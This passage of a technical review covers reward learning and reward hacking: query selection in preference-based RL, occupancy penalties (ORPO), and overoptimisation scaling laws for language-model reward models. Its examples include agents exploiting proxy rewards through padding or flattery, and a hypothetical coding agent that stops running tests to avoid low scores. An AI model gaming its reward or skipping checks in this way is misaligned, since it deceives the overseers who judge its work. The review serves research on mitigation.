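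QPA also differs from PEBBLE in ways other than its choice of queries. It draws half of the experience used to update the policy from recent trajectories, and it cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs to get more training data. To isolate the effect of query choice, Hu and colleagues use an appendix to compare PEBBLE with and without recent-behaviour queries on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. They report considerably higher returns with these queries. They also calculate how likely the current policy was to produce the segments in each query. This likelihood was low for ordinary PEBBLE and much higher with recent-behaviour queries.

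This experiment bears more directly than their others on where labels should come from, but it has two weaknesses. First, a policy assigns probabilities to actions, not states, so the likelihood presumably shows whether the policy would act as in the segment once it reached those states, but not how often it reaches them. Second, the settings list a query buffer of size 100 for PEBBLE, compared with 10 for QPA on these tasks. If both numbers count trajectories, PEBBLE was already ignoring the oldest behaviour, so the test compares fairly recent behaviour with very recent behaviour.

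Hu and colleagues also tried taking 20% or 50% of QPA's questions from the whole replay buffer, and returns on the locomotion tasks fell. Ross and Bagnell had success with a mixture of exploration data and the policy's own data, and the results probably differ because of what the additional data contained. Ross and Bagnell's exploration data could come from an expert. A replay buffer consists largely of attempts by earlier and worse policies, and, as Hu and colleagues point out, it yields high-reward segments only by chance. With only a hundred or so comparisons in total, there are also few to spare for such data.

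QPA gets labels for new behaviour because the policy itself explores. Its learning algorithm, SAC, rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, and removing that bonus substantially changed performance. Hu and colleagues suggest that asking only about very recent behaviour, with a very small buffer, yields little information because the two segments in a pair tend to look alike. Preference tests of an optimised policy have a more severe form of this problem, since both outputs may be the same.

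### When the true reward is not the best teacher

The scripted judge's labels always match the simulator's reward, but that reward can describe the task poorly. In Cheetah-run, a two-legged running figure earns reward in proportion to its forward speed. Hu and colleagues noticed that the scripted judge ranked a cheetah lying down but moving forward above one standing still, which people typically would not do. Agents trained on the scripted labels behaved more aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while those trained on 100 human comparisons moved more naturally. QPA also learned more efficiently than PEBBLE from the human comparisons, although the researchers supplied those labels themselves.

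Agents sometimes learn better from a learned reward than from the true one. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, QPA at first scored higher than an agent trained on the true reward. When the judge kept giving feedback throughout training, QPA also finished with a higher score on one of the two tasks. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than the true reward in their robotics tasks. Both groups suggest that the learned reward gives credit for behaviour that leads to reward later, as shaping does. Shaping can also make the on-policy error large, so a high true return is not evidence of a small reward error.

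### Later work on choosing questions

Later papers have mostly proposed further criteria for selecting queries. *SENIOR* (2025) describes QPA as a solution to query-policy misalignment and adds an incentive for the agent to explore rarely visited states that people prefer.

*STAIR* (2025) identifies a different problem in tasks with several stages. If one clip shows a robot reaching for a cup and the other shows it putting the cup on a shelf, a person may prefer the second just because the task is nearly finished. In an experiment, human judges clearly preferred clips that started later. In a simulation with this bias, comparing clips from the same stage led to more efficient learning than conventional selection. Recent behaviour can include every stage of a task, so asking only about recent clips would not remove the bias.

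*LEMUR* (2026) compares uniform selection with selection of the most uncertain pairs from a pool of candidates ten times as large. Selecting by uncertainty gave only a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more. Christiano and colleagues also found longer clips more informative per clip but less informative per frame. None of these experiments repeats the appendix test by Hu and colleagues, so the evidence for recent-behaviour queries on their own still comes mainly from three locomotion tasks.

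### Penalising the shift in occupancy

A developer can reduce on-policy error by collecting more labels or by keeping the policy near behaviour on which the reward is reliable. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues supports the second approach. Their control experiments use hand-written rewards, so they have no training set of labelled behaviour and use the reference policy in its place. In the short talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explains that the reference policy can represent the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward or, when the reward is learned, the policy that supplied the data.

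| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of decisions | Imitates real and hand-written government strategies |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Imitates a controller tuned by the simulator's designers |
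| Tomato gridworld | Counts every tomato as watered while the robot stands in a sprinkler | Follows a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

Most of these flaws are large but simple to describe. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), political cost has a weight of 10 in the pandemic task's true reward, the same as infections, but the proxy omits it.

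Laidlaw and colleagues first plotted the proxy and true rewards of the state-action pairs that each policy visited. Under the reference policies, the two were correlated in every task. For policies trained on the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true return fell below the reference policy's, so each case meets their definition of reward hacking.

Their remedy, Occupancy-Regularised Policy Optimisation (ORPO), maximises the proxy return minus a penalty for divergence between the occupancy measures. In a large environment nobody can write down these measures, so ORPO estimates density ratios from samples, repeating four steps:

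1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect the state-action pairs they visit.
2. Train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell which policy each pair came from. With equal numbers of samples, its ideal output is the logarithm of the density ratio. A pair that makes up 30% of the policy's samples and 1% of the reference policy's would get ln 30 ≈ 3.4.
3. Average the estimated density ratio over the policy's own samples and subtract 1, which gives the χ² divergence.
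4. Subtract λ/√χ² times the density ratio from the proxy reward at each pair, and update the policy with the adjusted reward.

The fourth step penalizes frequent visits to unfamiliar pairs. In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output approximated the exact log ratio well. But the χ² version exponentiates this output, so a small error at a rare pair can become very large. They therefore cap the adjustment and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Without the cap, training failed with numerical errors. Both the cap and the trimming affect the largest density ratios, which matter most in the theorem, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results.

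The table shows the median true return over five runs, with traffic and glucose returns in thousands. The results for each type of penalty are for the coefficient λ that gave the best true return.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
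| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| State occupancy, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State-action occupancy, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The glucose results give the clearest support for the theory. With χ² divergence, the state-action occupancy penalty recovers 86% of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward achieves. With KL, it recovers 81%. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of divergence and coefficient for the action penalty, and none had a median above the reference policy's. One would expect this because small changes in insulin doses add up. Whether the penalty compares occupancies or actions therefore matters far more here than which divergence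 it uses.

The results in the other tasks are less clear. In traffic, action penalties recover about 70% of the possible improvement, and the state-action occupancy penalty with χ² recovers 84%. A χ² penalty on the shift in states alone leaves the policy barely better than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that occupancy penalties consistently outperform action penalties therefore holds for the state-action version but not for the state-only version in traffic. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty, which uses KL, recovers only about a fifth of the possible improvement. In the gridworld, two penalised policies do better than the policy trained on the true reward, so that policy's score can't be a strict upper limit.

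### Choosing the coefficient without the true reward

The choice of the penalty coefficient λ matters, but selecting it by true return is possible only in a simulator. For the state-action χ² penalty in the glucose task, three of the seven coefficients beat the reference policy's return of −72.6, but the smallest coefficient gave −164.0 and the largest −113.3.

The largest coefficient is informative because a developer could have chosen it without knowing the true reward. It equals σ̂, the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The theorem's coefficient is σ̂ · √(1 − κ²), where κ is the correlation, and this never exceeds σ̂. With λ = σ̂, the state-action χ² penalty gave −1.85 in traffic, −12.20 in the pandemic task and 7.99 in the gridworld, all at least as good as the reference policy.

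In theory, the glucose result should not have been possible. The reference policy has a penalised gain of zero, so the best policy under the penalised objective has a gain of at least zero. The theorem guarantees that such a policy's true return is no lower than the reference policy's. The return of −113.3 was lower, which counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Some part of the practical method must therefore depart from the theorem's assumptions. The discriminator may estimate density ratios poorly, training may stop short of the best policy, or the policy may visit state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. The state-only χ² penalty gave a return of −57.1 with the same coefficient, so the problem isn't common to all occupancy penalties.

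### Follow-up work on ORPO

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same environments and configurations but corrects the proxy with feedback. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also trains on these tasks and compares ORPO with a max-min method, which optimises for the worst case. Neither paper tests whether the results hold beyond these simulators.

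The robust-optimisation paper also reports how much of a policy's occupancy falls on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. This is a useful check to report alongside χ², because the theorem excludes policies that visit such pairs, but a discriminator trained on samples gives only a large finite number where the density ratio is infinite. In a large environment, though, a finite sample can't show whether the reference policy never visits a pair or just rarely does.

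*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a different limitation in a set of gridworlds. In each gridworld, it compares a safe reference policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that hacks the observed reward. In many cases, no coefficient λ makes an ORPO-style objective rank the true-reward policy first.

For example, suppose the observed returns are 1 for the safe policy, 2 for the true-reward policy and 4 for the hacking policy, and that the last two are at distances 1 and 2 from the safe one. The true-reward policy beats the safe policy only if λ is below 1 and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 2, so no λ works. If the hacking policy were at distance 4, any λ between 2/3 and 1 would work. The penalty can therefore select the true-reward policy only when the hacking policy is sufficiently farther from the reference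 behaviour than the true-reward policy is.

This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a policy with a positive penalised gain is better than the reference. The test compares just three policies, and a fourth might score higher on the objective and be better than the reference, though not the best. Still, the result suggests that in some tasks a coefficient large enough to prevent hacking will also prevent most of the improvement, as perhaps happened in the pandemic task.

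### On-policy error remained unmeasured

None of the three groups reported the average of |r̂ − r| under a trained policy's occupancy measure, though they could easily have sampled it in their simulators. Christiano and colleagues and Hu and colleagues judged their rewards by the true returns of the resulting policies. The plots by Laidlaw and colleagues come closest, since they show both rewards on the state-action pairs that each policy visits. But one reward is a speed and the other a commuting time, so one would have to put them on a common scale before subtracting.

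Learned rewards have the same difficulty, and Christiano and colleagues rescale theirs to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. If the judge never makes mistakes, the comparisons don't even determine the reward's scale. Once a Bradley-Terry model ranks every labelled pair correctly, doubling all its rewards makes the observed choices more probable, so the size of r̂ depends on how it was trained. An evaluator would have to remove offset, scale and shaping before calculating the error, much as STARC does.

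In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip by minimising squared error. On the continuous control tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale.

A more direct experiment would train two reward models on equal numbers of labels, one using labels of old behaviour and the other using labels of recent behaviour. It would report each model's standardised error on its own training data and under the policy trained with that model, along with the true returns. If recent labels help by reducing on-policy error, the model trained on them should have lower on-policy error, even where its error over the whole replay buffer is higher. The returns that Hu and colleagues report are consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with recent labels producing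 a better-shaped reward.

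## Experiments with language models

For a chatbot, the true reward depends on what people think of the answers, and asking them throughout training is slow and expensive. Many experiments therefore replace people with a stronger reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the true reward. Researchers train a weaker reward model, the proxy, on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model, and then train a policy on the proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer cheaply, they can track both the proxy and gold returns as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on.

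### The gold reward model and its own errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred, and 10% of the pairs were held out for testing.

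Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero, then rescaled the scores to make the models comparable. The gap between the proxy return and the gold return is therefore roughly the growth in the average of r̂ − r under the policy's own distribution, the quantity Wahi suggests reporting. The control experiments did not measure this.

The weakness is that r here is only a stand-in. If g is the gold score, then

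E_{d^π}[r̂ − r] = E_{d^π}[r̂ − g] + E_{d^π}[g − r]

and the experiment measures only the first term on the right. The gold model learned from judgements of some earlier model's answers, so it can also go wrong as the policy moves away. If the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, padding raises both returns and the gap between them shows nothing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may limit how well their results transfer, and that the setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Shared mistakes of this kind would make the measured error too small.

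### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the initial policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. They measured the distance from the initial policy as d = √KL and fitted the gold return with

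- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold return rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy return keeps rising. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold return is back at its starting level at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning it gets there at e ≈ 2.7 times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula passed a fair test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

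The proxy and gold returns would differ somewhat even if the policy's answers stayed within the proxy's training distribution. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, selecting answers with high proxy scores also selects for high noise. When the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the proxy's gain is a gain in gold score, and the gold return never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution, although noise with a different distribution could also cause a fall.

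Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold return. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Held-out error can therefore help compare reward models trained on the same kind of pairs, even though it doesn't give the size of the on-policy error.

A KL penalty during reinforcement learning acted like early stopping. With or without the penalty, the gold return depended only on the policy's KL distance from the initial policy. At a given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy returns but no higher gold returns, so their on-policy error was larger. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for the same improvement,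 so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

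### How far more comparisons move the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy within K nats of the reference that learns from M comparisons, the gain in true return is at most

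σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit from K applies because picking the best of n draws gains about σ√(2 ln n) and costs about ln n nats. The limit from M applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. Moving further than about ln(pM) nats from the reference policy then brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that distance is about 8.0 nats.

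They varied M from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold return rose roughly linearly with √(ln M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for noiseless labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. This growth is very slow, because √(ln M) rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fits almost as well.

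The agreement is somewhat surprising because, under the model's assumptions, comparisons give no information about other answers. The test prompts never appeared in training, so the proxies must have generalised. Aouad and colleagues also kept 300 comparisons per prompt while varying the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so the improvement could come largely from the variety of prompts. They used only best-of-n and an exact reweighting of sampled answers, and left human preferences and policy training to future work.

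### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimisation as a problem of fitting a reward model to the wrong distribution. Suppose the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. With unlimited comparisons between pairs of the first policy's answers, training finds the parameters with the lowest loss on those pairs. A later policy produces different pairs, on which other parameters generally have a lower loss. More data from the first policy only improves the fit to that policy's pairs.

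In a small example, answers have one, two or three sentences, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its number of sentences by a constant w. The first policy writes one sentence 50% of the time, two 45% and three 5%. With unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons from this policy, the best w is 0.56. The model then correctly ranks 91% of the first policy's pairs with unequal true rewards, because most of these pairs compare a one-sentence answer with a two-sentence answer.

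Training on this reward favours longer answers. The true return rises from 0.45 to 0.59 as two-sentence answers become more common, then falls as three-sentence answers take over. When one-, two- and three-sentence answers make up 5%, 45% and 50% of the policy's output, the true return is again 0.45, and the reward model ranks only 9% of the policy's pairs correctly. Further optimisation reduces the true return to 0. With unlimited data, a reward model that could score each length separately would have learned the true rewards, and the true return would not have fallen.

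The argument therefore depends on misspecification, which seems a fair assumption for a billion-parameter reward model that has to imitate a much larger one, or people. With limited data, however, even a reward model that could represent the true reward may be wrong on rare answers, as in the A/B/C example.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose needs no new answers or labels. They keep the first policy's comparisons and weight each one by how much more often the current policy would produce that pair. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ to prompt x, with π₁ as the first policy and πᵢ as the current one, the weight is

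w(x, y₁, y₂) = [ πᵢ(y₁|x) · πᵢ(y₂|x) ] / [ π₁(y₁|x) · π₁(y₂|x) ]

The probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers y₁ cancel because neither depends on the policy. This leaves the product of the two answers' density ratios as the weight. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy.

In the sentence example, the current policy gives answers of one, two and three sentences 5%, 45% and 50% of the time. Pairs of one- and two-sentence answers get a weight of 0.1, and pairs of two- and three-sentence answers get a weight of 10. Refitting with these weights changes w from 0.56 to −0.56, so the reward now favours shorter answers. This is right for most of the current policy's pairs but wrong for pairs of one- and two-sentence answers. A corrected reward model is accurate only near the policy it was corrected for. Refitting when the true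 return was 0.59 would have given w = 0, and training would have stopped there.

In theory, one should refit the reward model after every policy update. Since this would cost too much, Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. Fit the reward model to the comparisons, weighted for the current policy. In the first stage all weights are 1.
2. Train the policy on this reward for 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty that holds it near the policy at the start of the stage instead of the original one.
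3. Reset the value network, which PPO uses to predict returns, and the optimiser's internal state, then begin the next stage.

Ackermann and colleagues also bound the loss on the current policy's pairs, but the bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. For whole responses, the bound is useless in practice because density ratios are enormous and each weight is the product of two of them. A few pairs with large weights would also dominate the fit. They therefore flatten the weights heavily in their language-model experiments.

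The experiments use an 8-billion-parameter gold model and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model scores above the dataset's reference answer. Only the first row gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Task and policy | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
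| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row shows a gain of 10.7 percentage points, nearly six standard errors if the runs are independent. PPO and the three-stage method trained on the same number of samples in that comparison, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. (The 6.9B runs used a variant of PPO called GRPO.) A poor PPO run probably inflated the largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, since DPO reached 64.8% on the same task. In the chat task, the gains are small and come from single runs.

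When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The improvement is therefore less likely to depend on one gold model's quirks, although a policy trained on a judge's labels can still learn that judge's mistakes.

### What causes the gain

The staged method changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on Pythia 1B summaries, with one run each:

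| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with resets to the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Refitting the reward model adds 1.1 points compared with two stages, or 4.2 compared with three. The standard deviations across three seeds are about 2 to 3 points, so a single run can't establish a difference of this size.

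The weights are also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raise each one to the power 0.001. A pair that is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under the current policy gets a weight of e^0.1, or about 1.1. They also compare the current policy with a mixture of 90% first policy and 10% current policy, which caps the ratio at 10 and the flattened weight at 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Pairs that have become less likely can still lose weight, but even a log-ratio of −100 only reduces the weight to about 0.9. In the sentence example, weights this flat would leave w at 0.56, so the refitted model would repeat the original mistake.

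The published explanation is that the exponent roughly averages the density ratios over the tokens of an answer. For answers of 106 tokens, averaging would require an exponent of about 0.009, or 0.005 for a pair of answers. The experiments therefore correct for much less of the shift than even this average would.

The win rate showed no clear trend as the reweighting got stronger. Without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. For a log-ratio of 100, these exponents give weights from 1.1 to 20. All the staged runs beat PPO whatever the exponent, so reweighting may not be the main reason for their advantage.

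The missing comparison is a run that moves the reference, makes the resets and refits the reward model with equal weights. There is some reason to expect such a run to do well. If every stage reaches its optimum, exponential tilting gives, after two stages with learned rewards r̂₁ and r̂₂,

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp( [r̂₁(x,y) + r̂₂(x,y)] / β )

This is the policy that ordinary training would produce with the average of the two rewards and half the penalty coefficient. When the reward model stays the same, moving the reference only weakens the penalty. When a new reward model replaces it, the policy also in effect optimises the average of two models, which cancels mistakes they don't share. Training a second reward model on the same comparisons could provide this benefit without correcting for the shift.

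The test of weaker penalties fits this explanation. Tuning β improved ordinary PPO, but the staged method still did better. The difference could come from averaging, from reweighting, or from PPO not fully reaching the optimum. Retraining the reward model more often than every 100,000 samples made results worse, although the theory calls for retraining after every update. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value network is inaccurate just after each reset.

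Their clearest evidence for reweighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a reward model with only four hidden units, and unflattened weights. In that experiment, they measured how often the reward model correctly ranks the current policy's own actions. This accuracy fell during ordinary training, and refitting with weights restored it. Reporting the same measure for the language models, with weighted and equal-weight refits side by side, would show how much the correction contributes. For now, the language-model results show that staged training helps, but give little evidence that it helps because it corrects the reward model for the policy's distribution.

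### Fresh labels and repeated rounds

Labelling the current policy's answers provides information that reweighting can't. If the first policy never wrote a certain kind of answer, reweighting comparisons between its answers can't show what people think of that kind.

Gao and colleagues worked out what repeated rounds of labelling might achieve. They split a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, and assume that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

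R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Under this formula, the peak after k rounds is k times as far out and k times as high as after one. They expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. The loss from independent noise, which they associate with α, remains regardless of the number of rounds.

Simulations support only part of this prediction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to supply new labels in each round. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust choice, probably because it removes behaviour the policy learned by exploiting an earlier reward model, but it left less room for optimisation.

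The labels have to contain new information about the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with their own version of an approach that samples new answers from the current policy but generates the labels automatically. For each prompt, the policy writes ten answers, and another model groups those that mean the same. An answer from the largest group counts as preferred to one from any other group. The reward model trains on pairs from the current policy's distribution, but the labels only indicate which answer is more typical. If a policy has learned to pad most of its answers, such labels will favour padding. On Pythia 1B summaries, the approach had a win rate of 57.1 ± 9.7%, no better than PPO's 62.9%.

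### Adapting to unlabelled answers

Another option is to use the new answers without labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model called DIAL on labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from another. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding. A reward head learns from the labelled comparisons, while a second head, the critic, learns to tell the two sources apart. The language model is trained to produce embeddings that make the sources harder for the critic to distinguish. The aim is for the reward to depend only on features both sources share.

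To justify this, Wu and Choudhury offer a bound on the reward model's ranking error on the unlabelled source. They say this error is at most the error on the labelled source plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the sources, where K limits how fast the learned reward can change. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike a density ratio, it stays finite even if the sources don't overlap. But the bound can hold only if the true ranking carries over between the sources. If people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, a reward model can rank every pair just below 200 words correctly and every pair just above it incorrectly, even though the distance between the two sets of answers is small.

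The DIAL experiments with language models took their unlabelled data from other languages, informal text and longer essays, never from the current outputs of a policy in training. They measured the reward model's accuracy and didn't train policies on it. DIAL worked best when the wording changed but the basis for judging stayed the same. In transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, close to that of reward models trained on labels in the target language. In transfer from short argument fragments to full student essays, it raised the rank correlation with the true scores only from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 for a reward model trained on labelled essays.

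An over-optimised policy is probably closer to the essay case, or worse. Its answers may differ from the training answers in precisely the padding or flattery that exploits the reward model. Making the two sets indistinguishable could remove the features the reward model needs to penalise those answers.

### Penalties and KL distance

A penalty lowers on-policy error without correcting the learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues included a language-model task when they tested their theorem. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while optimising it with a χ² penalty gave 16.94 ± 0.07 and with a KL penalty 16.81 ± 0.27.

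Having a penalty thus mattered far more than which divergence it used. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL result, so it doesn't show that χ², the divergence in the theorem, is better here. For single answers, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions, so the task can't show the large advantage that occupancy penalties had in the glucose simulator. Both penalised policies improved on the reference by only about half a point. This is consistent with the early-stopping behaviour that Gao and colleagues observed, where a penalty keeps the policy from going past the peak but doesn't raise it.

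### Longer reasoning, tools and conversations

The experiments by Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues score one answer to one prompt, so only the distribution of answers can shift. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes generation token by token, with the text so far as the state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so almost every state the policy reaches is new to the reward model. As the policy changes, the reward model has to extrapolate further. Pan and colleagues think this helps explain why a minor rewording can substantially change the reward model's score.

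Some reward models for mathematical reasoning score every step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. This gives the policy feedback on each step, but the return then includes an error for each step too. If the reward model overrates every plausible-looking step by 0.1, a policy can raise its learned return by 1 by adding ten such steps that do nothing to solve the problem.

When a language model uses tools or holds a conversation, the distribution of states shifts too. For example, if a coding agent's reward model gives low scores to transcripts with failed tests, the agent may learn to stop running tests. Its later states then contain no test results, so the reward model must score code without evidence that its training transcripts usually included. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimisation to get worse with long-running agents.

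Reweighting old comparisons also becomes harder. The probabilities of the tools' outputs cancel in the weight, but the density ratios of the agent's own messages multiply. If each of ten messages is ten times as likely under the current policy, the transcript has a density ratio of 10¹⁰, and a pair of such transcripts has a weight of 10²⁰. The options are then to flatten the weights until they correct almost nothing or to collect new labels on the agent's current behaviour.

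## Evidence from reward-model benchmarks and deployed systems

Labels on a policy's current answers are expensive, so developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with a good answer and one or more worse ones, mostly written by other language models. A high score shows that the reward model ranks those answers well. Whether it also predicts the quality of the resulting policy depends largely on how the developer uses the reward model.

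### Selecting the best of n answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) present *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unused questions from real users. In most categories a reward model has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. To test what the scores predict, they had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. Across the reward models, the quality of the selected answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

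Best-of-n selection is a favourable case for benchmarks because it uses only the ranking of the answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Best-of-n also can't move far from the initial policy. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so its density ratio relative to the initial policy is at most n. With n = 16, the on-policy error is therefore at most 16 times the average error on the initial policy's answers.

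### Training by reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 different reward models in turn. Nine matched the policy, meaning they came from the same family of language models and had learned from comparisons on similar prompts. Malik and colleagues made three more matching models deliberately bad by training them on reversed labels. The other five had either a different base model (the language model from which the reward model is made) or different training prompts.

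| Reward models | Benchmark score | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three with reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two with different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three with a different base model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks. The policy's score before PPO was 54.1.)

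Among the nine matched reward models, PPO results barely depended on the benchmark score. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 also made the best selections in best-of-16 sampling, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

In the published scores, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is +0.72 across all 17, but −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is +0.66. A benchmark can therefore screen out very bad reward models for PPO, but here it was misleading about which of the good ones to use.

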